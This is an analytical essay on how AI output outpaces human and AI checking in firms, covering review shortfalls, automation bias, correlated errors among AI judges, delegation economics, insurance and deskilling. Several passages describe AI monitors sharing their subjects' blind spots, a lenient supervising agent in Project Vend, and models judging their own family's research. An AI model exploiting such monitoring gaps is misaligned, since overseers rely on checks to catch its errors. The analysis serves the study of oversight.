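Software companies already face this shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the pull requests of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. The company as a whole had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

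| Share of proposed changes | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a word.

The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because developers would have undone more of the extra code if it had often broken the program at once.

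Reverts reveal much less about faults that appear late. Before developers revert a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than writing a fix. Developers won't revert a change because it opened a security hole until someone discovers the hole. By the time code turns out to be hard to maintain, two years of later work may depend on it, so developers are more likely to work around it than to revert it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

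Growth also hides slow faults here. Tripling in a little over 13 months is growth of roughly 8% a month. By the earlier formula for a growing system, faults that take six months on average to surface would then appear at about two-thirds of their true rate. Such faults could have become 50% more common per change without raising the share of reverts.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, to study what happens to the extra code written with AI tools. Developers who adopted every generation of these tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (packaged, installable versions). The number of new apps rose in large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

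Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and each release may contain more than before. But their explanation fits what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. When reviewers can't keep up, a firm has to let finished work wait or check it less, and that company mostly checked it less.

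### Accepting a machine's answer too readily

Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to agree with whatever they are checking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, even when other information contradicts it. Shaw and Nave tested this in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly randomized whether it would be right. According to PsyPost, people answered about 46% of the puzzles correctly without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong.

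Professionals working in their own field do better, but wrong AI answers can still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then answer again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

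Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have concerned harder questions. Still, a firm that asks its agent to cite evidence for each recommendation may make people more likely to accept bad recommendations as well as good ones.

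The physicians also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. An office reviewer usually sees the agent's recommendation first and may never form an independent view.

Experiments report different rates of automation bias, partly because they count it differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Counted the same way, the 17 cases in the skin study are 2% of its 736 decisions, but they are 35% of the cases in which a physician needed to resist the AI's advice. The 35% figure matters more for a reviewer whose job is to stop mistakes. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of the bias, or none, when experts did realistic tasks from their own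 jobs. Some earlier experiments had used online workers with little reason to care about the answers.

The effort a correction takes also affects how many errors people correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, a task much like office work. People corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right figure themselves. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors, so a firm's choice of reviewer may matter more than a bonus.

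In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described two problems with having people monitor automatic control in industrial plants. The first is that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. Bainbridge asked how human judgment could tell which decisions to accept if it wasn't good enough to make them, and concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

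People can check much of the office work that agents do. A reviewer can set the pace, reread a file and compare an invoice with the order, even if the agent processes invoices better overall. But checking is impossible when a reviewer has to approve an agent's choice of job candidate with no better information than the agent had.

A more accurate agent can make the reviewer's job harder. If 0.1% of files are wrong, someone who reads 100 a day will come across one mistake every ten working days on average, and has little reason to expect one in the next file. The mistakes that are left may also be harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when developers train an agent on human feedback, the remaining errors will resemble those that people miss.

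Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers designed a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Polished work that colleagues have to repair

Reviewers could once spot careless work quickly because it usually looked careless. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers used clear prose as a proxy for clear thought. This worked while writing well was hard, but AI can now produce polished text on any subject. The same is true of office reports and slides.

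Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help with the task. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. According to Fortune (2025), about half of those surveyed thought less of the colleagues who sent it.

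BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. But $186 a month for all 10,000 employees comes to about $22 million a year. The $9 million figure makes sense only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop.

These are all recipients' own estimates. The researchers didn't inspect the documents or confirm that AI had written them, and the published figures include no comparison with the time people spend repairing poor work by humans. BetterUp also sells a service it presents as a remedy. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people find such work a nuisance, but weak evidence of what it costs. It does identify extra work that a count of finished documents would miss, since the sender saves time and a colleague does the checking.

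### AI checkers with the same blind spots

An AI checker could read all 2,000 files a day, but it can only catch mistakes that it recognises. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes fall in a blind spot that the checker shares, and the checker catches 80% of the rest. Out of 100 mistakes, it would catch 40. A second checker with the same blind spot would catch eight of the ten left outside it, for a total of 48, and no number of such checkers could catch more than 50. Two checkers that each caught 80% of all mistakes would together catch 96 if their misses were independent.

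The firm may still believe the 80% figure if it tested the checker on mistakes people planted instead of mistakes its agent makes. In Project Vend, a real case, the chief executive agent was a weak check on the shopkeeper it supervised. It was lenient, and both agents ran on the same model.

Using another company's model as a checker helps less than one might expect, because it may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from options that would tempt anyone. But the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Kim and colleagues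 also found that judge models, which developers use in training, overrated models weaker than themselves, because the judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel that votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

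effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better.

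Kohli's models are now old, and some of their "errors" were minority opinions on ambiguous sentences. Yet *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with another set of judges, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

A firm could treat disagreement between models as a sign of error. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that looking for contradictions does not catch a mistake that the models share and apply consistently.

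### What makes a second checker useful

A panel that votes discards some of what its members know. If only one of nine checkers notices a false figure, the other eight outvote that checker. A firm that investigates every fault any checker reports would find the error.

Using several AI systems together can catch errors that any one of them would miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The worst system caught 30 and the best 71, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made them reliable at spotting what was missing.

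Pooling reports also increases the number of false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. How many there are seems to depend heavily on the task. In the Brazilian tax records described earlier, the agent raised far more false alarms than it found additional real defects. But in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers about papers in Nature journals to be correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. A mixed panel is therefore likely to notice more than an all-AI panel of the same size.

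A checker can also be useful because it has information that the worker's draft doesn't contain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed AI drafts about companies' financial statements and could look up lines in the original statements, one at a time. It caught none of the planted defects with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

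The experiment counted each look-up as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking every line takes nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (27 minutes divided by 600). If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead, checking every line would save time at any error rate above 0.45%. To make this choice, a firm needs to know the error rate and the time lost to a missed error, and for slow work it may know neither.

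A checker with different tools or incentives from the worker's may be less likely to repeat its mistakes. A program that adds up a column won't accept a total because it looks plausible, as language models tend to. If developers trained both the worker and the checker to score well with the same grader, both may favour a confident recommendation. A firm might therefore prefer a checker trained to find faults that someone later confirms, though a checker rewarded for every fault it reports will probably report trivial ones.

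Checking work can also be easier than doing it. A consultant may need weeks to write a report, but a reviewer can find out in minutes whether a book it cites exists. Wei's argument about which tasks AI will learn rests on this asymmetry, which also lets a weaker checker supervise a stronger worker on some tasks. But if the consultant recommends merging two departments, the reviewer is no better able than the consultant to tell whether the merger will work.

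### Results that no file contains yet

Nobody can look up an event that hasn't happened. An investigator who suspects that a benefit applicant has a second job can ask the employer. But suppose an agent recommends that a firm lease a second warehouse for five years. The firm will benefit only if customers place enough orders, and they haven't yet decided whether to.

| | What a reviewer can check on the day |
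|---|---|
| Facts | Whether the rent matches the landlord's offer and the sales figures match the ledger |
| Reasoning | Whether the forecast follows from those figures, and whether the agent considered renting by the month |
| Procedure | Whether the agent obtained the required quotes and the right manager will sign |
| Result | Nothing, because the orders that would fill the warehouse don't exist |

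A reviewer may predict fewer orders than the agent does, but that is also a forecast, and no one can tell which is better until the orders come in. If the reviewer is another model trained on much the same text, its agreement is even weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because both models may predict the same growth for the same reasons.

A perfect review can therefore leave most failures in place. Suppose 20 of 100 such proposals would fail, five of them because of a mistake visible in the file. The reviewer stops those five and approves the other 95, of which 15, or 16%, still fail. A firm that reported the 95% approval rate as the agent's accuracy would be treating approval as success, although only 80 of the 100 proposals would succeed.

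A same-day review can achieve more when more failures begin with something already in the file. Robodebt's central fault was there from the start, so lawyers could object to it before the first false debt was issued.

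## Why firms delegate work they cannot check

An agent that recommends a five-year warehouse lease saves a manager weeks of work now, but the firm won't know for years whether the warehouse pays. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a model of when firms will accept such a trade. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do.)

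### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model compares two costs for each task. The first is the cost to automate it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

This cost falls as computers improve and as more knowledge becomes available, whether public or the firm's own. A firm uses an agent once the cost drops below the wage of a person who could do the task. The second is the cost to verify the work:

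c_H = w(S) × t / S

Here t is the feedback delay, S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the wage a checker with that experience earns. The firm has the work checked only if c_H is below its checking budget, B.

Suppose a checker earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 10. Checking a programmer's work costs $1 if the test results arrive in six minutes, while checking a supplier's work costs $60,000 if the contract runs for three years, or about 6,000 working hours.

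Experience lowers the cost of checking, because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it, but experts also earn more. If a checker with twice the experience earns three times as much, the cost of checking rises by half. Catalini and colleagues expect costs to rise in this way in specialised work with long delays.

### Four zones of work

The two costs divide work into four zones. The table gives one or two examples of each, from programming and procurement (buying what a firm needs).

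| | Cheap enough to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for an agent to do | Safe industrial zone: writing the sales-tax function, matching invoices to orders | Runaway risk zone: choosing a supplier for three years |
| Cheaper for a person to do | Human artisan zone: feeling whether a fabric sample is good enough | Pure tacit zone: earning the trust that gets the firm served first in a shortage |

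The sales-tax function fits in one zone, but a procurement role has tasks in all four. Choosing the supplier is the risky part because nobody can check the result in advance, as with the warehouse lease.

Suppose a firm has 100 equally important tasks, with 50 in the safe zone, 20 in the runaway zone, 20 in the artisan zone and 10 in the tacit zone. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check, here 50%. The measurability gap is the proportion that agents can do cheaply minus the proportion that people can afford to check. Agents can cheaply do the safe and runaway tasks, and people can afford to check the safe and artisan tasks. Both proportions are 70%, so the gap is zero, even though agents do 20 runaway tasks that nobody checks. The 20 artisan tasks cancel out the runaway tasks in the subtraction. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge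 this problem and say that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks. If agents became cheap enough to do all 100 tasks and nothing else changed, the gap would be 30%, the same as the unchecked proportion.

The model then estimates the harm from unchecked work:

external cost = work done by agents × share that nobody checks × share of the unchecked work that goes against what people wanted

If agents complete 1,000 tasks a month, nobody checks 300 of them, and 10% of those 300 go wrong in this way, the external harm is 30 tasks a month. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks good until its real results arrive. An externality is a harm that falls on people outside the decision, so strictly only part of this harm qualifies, since the firm suffers some of it too. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) raises the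 same concern, that firms keep the gains from unchecked agents while the risk spreads across society.

### How well the model describes checking

The formula for the cost of checking multiplies the checker's wage by the wait for the result, but a checker who spends two hours on a supplier contract doesn't then sit idle for three years. Catalini and colleagues reply that the firm pays for the hours of inspection and also for the checker to remain responsible until the result arrives.

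This is a reasonable defence of including the delay, but not of the formula itself. One person can be responsible for a hundred contracts at once, and the formula would count their full wage a hundred times. The price of responsibility should also depend on how much could be lost. Suppose the two hours cost $200, and there is a 2% chance that the checker misses an error costing $100,000. Inspection and expected loss then total $2,200, far below the formula's $60,000. For a contract a hundred times as large, the expected loss would be $200,000, but the formula would still give $60,000.

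The model also treats each task as either checkable or not. If checking an invoice costs $5 and the firm will pay only $1, the invoice counts as uncheckable. But the firm could check one invoice in ten, at an average cost of 50 cents per invoice, and learn roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. Catalini and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that sampling is inevitable. Sampling helps much less with the supplier contract, whose result nobody can inspect yet.

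*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead treats checking as a matter of degree. A little effort catches obvious errors, while more effort allows for repeating the calculation or consulting an expert. Even so, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make the worker switch abruptly from not delegating to delegating, with or without checks. The sharp boundaries between zones may therefore be more realistic than the assumption behind them that work is either checked or not.

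A more serious weakness is that nobody has fitted the model to data. Catalini and colleagues assume the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power. They predict that people's ability to check will decline, but this also assumes that firms will stop training future checkers in junior posts. They do point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. But tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train models on, so this pattern doesn't show that the cost of checking held back other uses.

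Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the paper's ideas but asked whether it was "theory slop", because parts of the economic theory seemed to be there for show. Clark also thought some passages read like AI-generated text, but admitted there was no way to know. The paper acknowledges help from four AI models. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* is more favourable and praises the paper's clear explanation of the problems of using AI on a large scale. The model is most useful for sorting tasks and asking who bears the losses from mistakes. It can't show what share of real office work falls in the runaway zone.

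AI may also make checking cheaper. In the paper's model, a firm can choose between a human checker and an AI one, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. The model also assumes that AI checking makes agents drift from people's intentions much faster, because the checker shares the worker's blind spots. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini thinks AI checking creates false confidence.

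The tests of AI judges showed that shared errors are real, but Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the size of the effect. They also compare AI checking with human checking. For a firm that can't afford a human checker, the alternative is no checking at all, so even an AI checker that catches 40 mistakes in 100 is useful. It does harm if the firm overestimates how many mistakes it catches and delegates much more work as a result.

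### A rule for one firm

A firm doesn't need to know its measurability gap to decide whether to delegate. It can compare the saving it gets now with the loss it expects to bear later:

delegate if saving today > firm's share of the loss × expected loss / (1 + r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of years until the loss occurs, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the firm could earn on its money. The expected loss is the extra loss compared with having a person do the work, since people also choose bad suppliers.

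Suppose delegating the choice of suppliers saves a firm $100,000 today and causes an expected loss of $300,000 in four years. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is equivalent to 300,000 / 1.1⁴, or about $205,000, today. If the firm bears 40% of the loss, its share is about $82,000, which is less than it saves, so it delegates. The firm gains about $18,000, while other people lose the equivalent of about $123,000 today.

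| Years until the loss | Value today of the whole loss | The firm's 40% | Does the firm delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $273,000 | $109,000 | No |
| 2 | $248,000 | $99,000 | Yes, just |
| 4 | $205,000 | $82,000 | Yes |
| 12 | $96,000 | $38,000 | Yes |

Delay alone can therefore reverse the decision. With a twelve-year delay, even a firm that bore the whole loss would delegate. The decision also depends on the discount rate, since at 3% instead of 10%, the firm would count about $107,000 of the four-year loss and would not delegate.

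For the same reason, a firm may skip a check that is worth making. Suppose a $60,000 review would prevent half of the four-year loss. The review would be worth about $102,000 to everyone together but only $41,000 to the firm, so the firm doesn't pay for it.

The rule assumes that the firm can estimate the loss, but with a new agent and a four-year delay, the firm may have no records to use. The saving appears in this year's budget, so a manager may well treat an unmeasured loss as zero. A manager could also overestimate the loss by ignoring what human buyers would have lost on the same contracts. If they would have lost $250,000, the agent's extra loss is only $50,000, and delegating benefits everyone.

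### Why a firm may count only part of the loss

**Harm to outsiders.** A firm bears little of the loss when an agent's mistakes harm other people. If an agent wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the applicant loses a job and will probably never find out why. Robodebt's false demands harmed the people who received them long before they cost the government anything.

A firm may also escape a loss because nobody can trace it to the decision that caused it. Suppose a firm's agent chooses an unsuitable supplier, and a part from that supplier later fails and stops a customer's factory for a week. The customer might blame the part, its own maintenance or bad luck. The firm pays nothing unless the customer can show that the agent chose an unsuitable supplier.

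**Limited liability.** A company's owners normally lose no more than they have invested. Suppose the expected loss of $300,000 is a 10% chance of a $3 million claim, and the company has $1.2 million. It can pay at most $1.2 million, so its expected loss is $120,000, or 40% of the total, and the claimants bear the rest. A small company with little to lose may therefore take risks that a large one would refuse.

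**Managers who leave early.** Many management mistakes, such as a poor choice of supplier, mainly hurt the firm itself. The firm may then bear close to 100% of the loss, and at $205,000 it should refuse to delegate. But the decision is made by a manager, who may leave before the loss appears. If one manager in five leaves or changes jobs each year, the chance that this manager will still be in the post after four years is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A manager who gets full credit for the saving, and expects blame only while still in the post, counts about $84,000 of the loss and delegates.

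The one-in-five figure is only an example, and a bad decision can hurt a manager even after a move to another job. But a future employer would have to learn about the loss and separate it from everything else that happened in those four years. Amore and Schwenen's finding that lucky chief executives moved to better-paid jobs suggests that employers don't always do this well. Deferred pay is one possible remedy.

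Competition makes it more expensive for a firm to refuse to delegate. Suppose delegating would save a firm $100,000, but its 60% share of the expected loss over four years is $123,000. The firm refuses. If a rival then delegates and cuts its prices, refusing might cost the firm another $40,000 in lost sales. Delegating is now worth $140,000 to the firm, so it follows the rival, even though its expected loss is still $123,000. Murray reports that Catalini and colleagues see this pressure as one reason companies put AI systems to work before people have fully checked them.

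Firms also benefit from one another's checking. If one firm pays to discover how agents misread supplier contracts, its competitors can use the same lesson for free. Catalini and colleagues argue that each firm will therefore spend less on checking than would be best for all of them.

### What insurers do about AI losses

Insurance could make firms take late losses seriously, because an insurer that expects a loss in four years charges for it today. But if the premium doesn't depend on how carefully a firm checks its agents, insurance gives the firm less reason to prevent losses, since the insurer pays for them.

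For years, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had not priced the risk, so firms paid no higher premiums for using AI carelessly.

That began to change in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance covers claims that other people make against a business. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions:

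- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
- Another excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the cover for a firm's products and completed work.

By July, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes had seen more insurers file with state regulators to use these exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many would do so. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients hadn't checked their cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers remain silent on AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Some British insurers, however, now state that they cover AI, according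 to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

AI can repeat the same mistake many times, which is one reason for caution. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted inspection system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods and causes thousands of identical claims. Insurers can cope with a thousand unrelated accidents because the total is fairly predictable, but a thousand claims from one faulty system arrive together or not at all. Insurers also have little history to help them estimate the chance of this happening. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

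Insurers have been reacting to AI before many claims have arrived. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, as seeing "very limited claim activity to date". Doyle opposes broad exclusions, and a colleague argues that AI will often be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. The low number of claims is weak evidence that losses are low, because claims for mistakes that appear late may take years to arrive.

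Insurance exclusions give a firm more reason to check work if it knows about them, because it bears more of the loss. A firm that hasn't read its policy will behave as before, and one that can't pay will leave the loss with its victims. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that insurers' withdrawal will also discourage useful applications of AI. These exclusions matter less when a firm chooses a bad supplier or hires the wrong person, because general liability insurance doesn't normally pay for a firm's own bad decisions.

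Some insurers do cover AI agents after testing them. Catalini and colleagues describe a voice agent that the company ElevenLabs launched with insurance in February 2026. The agent first had to pass simulated attacks, which gave insurers a measure of its risk. Such tests are better at catching mistakes that show up during a conversation than mistakes that take years to appear.

### What makes firms hold back

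A firm that sells unreliable work may lose its customers. Murray reports that Catalini expects the most successful firms to be those that understand the risks of AI work well enough to guarantee it. But reputation depends on customers learning which firms did good work. If they can't tell checked work from unchecked work, the cheaper unchecked work may sell better.

Legal liability can help by raising the firm's share of the loss. In the example, raising it from 40% to 50% would make the firm count $102,000 and refuse to delegate. Wu (2026) argues in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* that making firms liable for unchecked work would turn safety into a competitive advantage. Liability works only if the injured person can still trace the harm and the firm still has the money to pay.

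Regulators can require a minimum standard of checking, whether or not the firm considers it worthwhile. Catalini and colleagues expect banks and hospitals to use agents for drafting and sorting cases before letting them make decisions, since mistakes in these fields can lead to audits or the loss of a licence. They expect less regulated firms to delegate sooner and add checks only after something goes wrong.

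Firms may also delegate slowly because the work is hard to automate. According to Catalini and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years, partly because it would struggle with tasks that depend on context and lack an objective measure of success. If so, firms would have little reason to delegate the work that is hardest to check. AI has since improved rapidly on freelance projects, which weakens this argument but doesn't show that agents can make good long-term decisions.

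Firms need time to connect even capable agents to their systems and set up ways to check them. A firm that begins with one product line can see some results before it delegates the rest. It has less time to learn if a competitor delegates everything at once.

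## Risks to skills, institutions and human control

A firm that has delegated too much can usually take the work back if it still employs people who know how to do it. This is much harder if those people have left, or if every other firm made the same mistake and needs the same experts.

### Losing the people who can check

Most experienced checkers began as juniors who did the work themselves. Matching thousands of invoices to orders, for example, teaches a person what a false invoice looks like. An AI agent can now do the matching for less, but a firm that cuts its junior posts to save money will run short of experts much later.

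Suppose a firm has 100 experienced checkers, 5% of them leave each year, and a junior needs eight years to become one. If the firm halves its intake of juniors today, it will still have 100 checkers in eight years, because the juniors already in training will replace those who leave. Ten years after that, it will have about 80. If it then restores the old intake, the number will still fall for another eight years, to about 70. Training also benefits whichever firm later hires the expert, so each firm has a reason to leave training to others.

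The evidence on junior hiring is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare workers of different ages. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. The pattern remained even without technology companies, which were cutting back for other reasons. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Both datasets end before agents could do a day's work alone, so they are weak evidence about hiring now.

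Experts who keep their jobs may also lose skills. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and some worried about losing the technical skills they needed to supervise its model, Claude.

The best-known measurements of how AI affects skills come from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using AI to point out possible growths. They counted only procedures that doctors performed without the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the study's 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI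 was introduced and 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the procedures weren't assigned at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection rates may have been falling already.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

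| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group was no better at the end than at the start. The AI helped them while it was on, but they neither learned from it nor lost skill.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian doctors used AI for only about 130 procedures each on average, and the trial counted polyps instead of adenomas. Its margin of error is also wide enough that the experienced group's rate could have fallen to about 23%, almost as low as in Poland. A missed adenoma can take years to become a cancer, so the detection rate is a proxy measure. A hospital that didn't track it might not notice for a long time that its doctors had become worse.

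Losing a skill does harm only if people still need it. Few accountants can still add long columns in their heads, but calculators do it better. Expertise still seems to matter in work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. Firms therefore have a reason to keep the experts they have, and rising pay for scarce experts should eventually persuade more people to train, though they would need years to become experts.

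### The same mistake in many organisations

If 1,000 firms each have a 2% chance a year of making a serious tax error, and their errors are unrelated, about 20 firms will make one in a typical year and hardly ever more than 40. If all 1,000 rely on one AI model, and whether they make the error depends only on the model, there will be no errors in 49 years out of 50 and 1,000 in the other. The average is the same, but accountants and tax officials with the capacity for 20 cases a year can't sort out 1,000 at once.

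Firms that use the same model may also take longer to discover its mistakes. A firm often learns that something is wrong when its costs or rate of bad debts differ from its competitors'. If the competitors use the same agent, their figures will be wrong in the same direction and the comparison will look normal. Using a different company's model gives only partial protection, since models tend to share errors.

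If employers share a hiring model, it could shut some people out of work altogether. Suppose each employer has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If ten employers judge independently, the chance that all of them reject the applicant is about one in 170,000. If they all use the same model with the same criteria, the chance is 30%. Nobody would then see how such applicants perform at work, because no employer would have hired one.

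In a well-documented example of common failure, many American hospitals used an older kind of AI, a tool from the software company Epic, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recounts that the tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already recognised. Although sepsis becomes apparent within days, outsiders still had to compare the tool's predictions with patients' records to expose the problem.

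One advantage of shared mistakes is that a single discovery can correct them for everyone. If one firm finds out why an agent misreads a type of contract, the developer can fix the model for all its customers. This works only if the firm reports what it found and the developer tells the other customers to recheck their old contracts. Firms also give the same model different instructions and data, so their mistakes will overlap less than in the tax example. How much less is unknown and probably varies by task.

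### AI research that AI increasingly leads

AI companies delegate some of their research to their models, and some of that research takes a long time to verify. A model can test within hours whether a change makes training faster. The company needs much longer to learn whether a research direction was worth six months of work, and it never sees what the alternative would have produced. Confirming that a model is safe is harder still, because a model that behaves badly once in a million tasks will pass almost any test of a few thousand tasks.

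In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which were in effect judging work by their own model family and may have missed some of the same mistakes. It also isn't clear how much a share of the work shows about who made the important decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic counted the 26% against the company, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such things were ordinary business.

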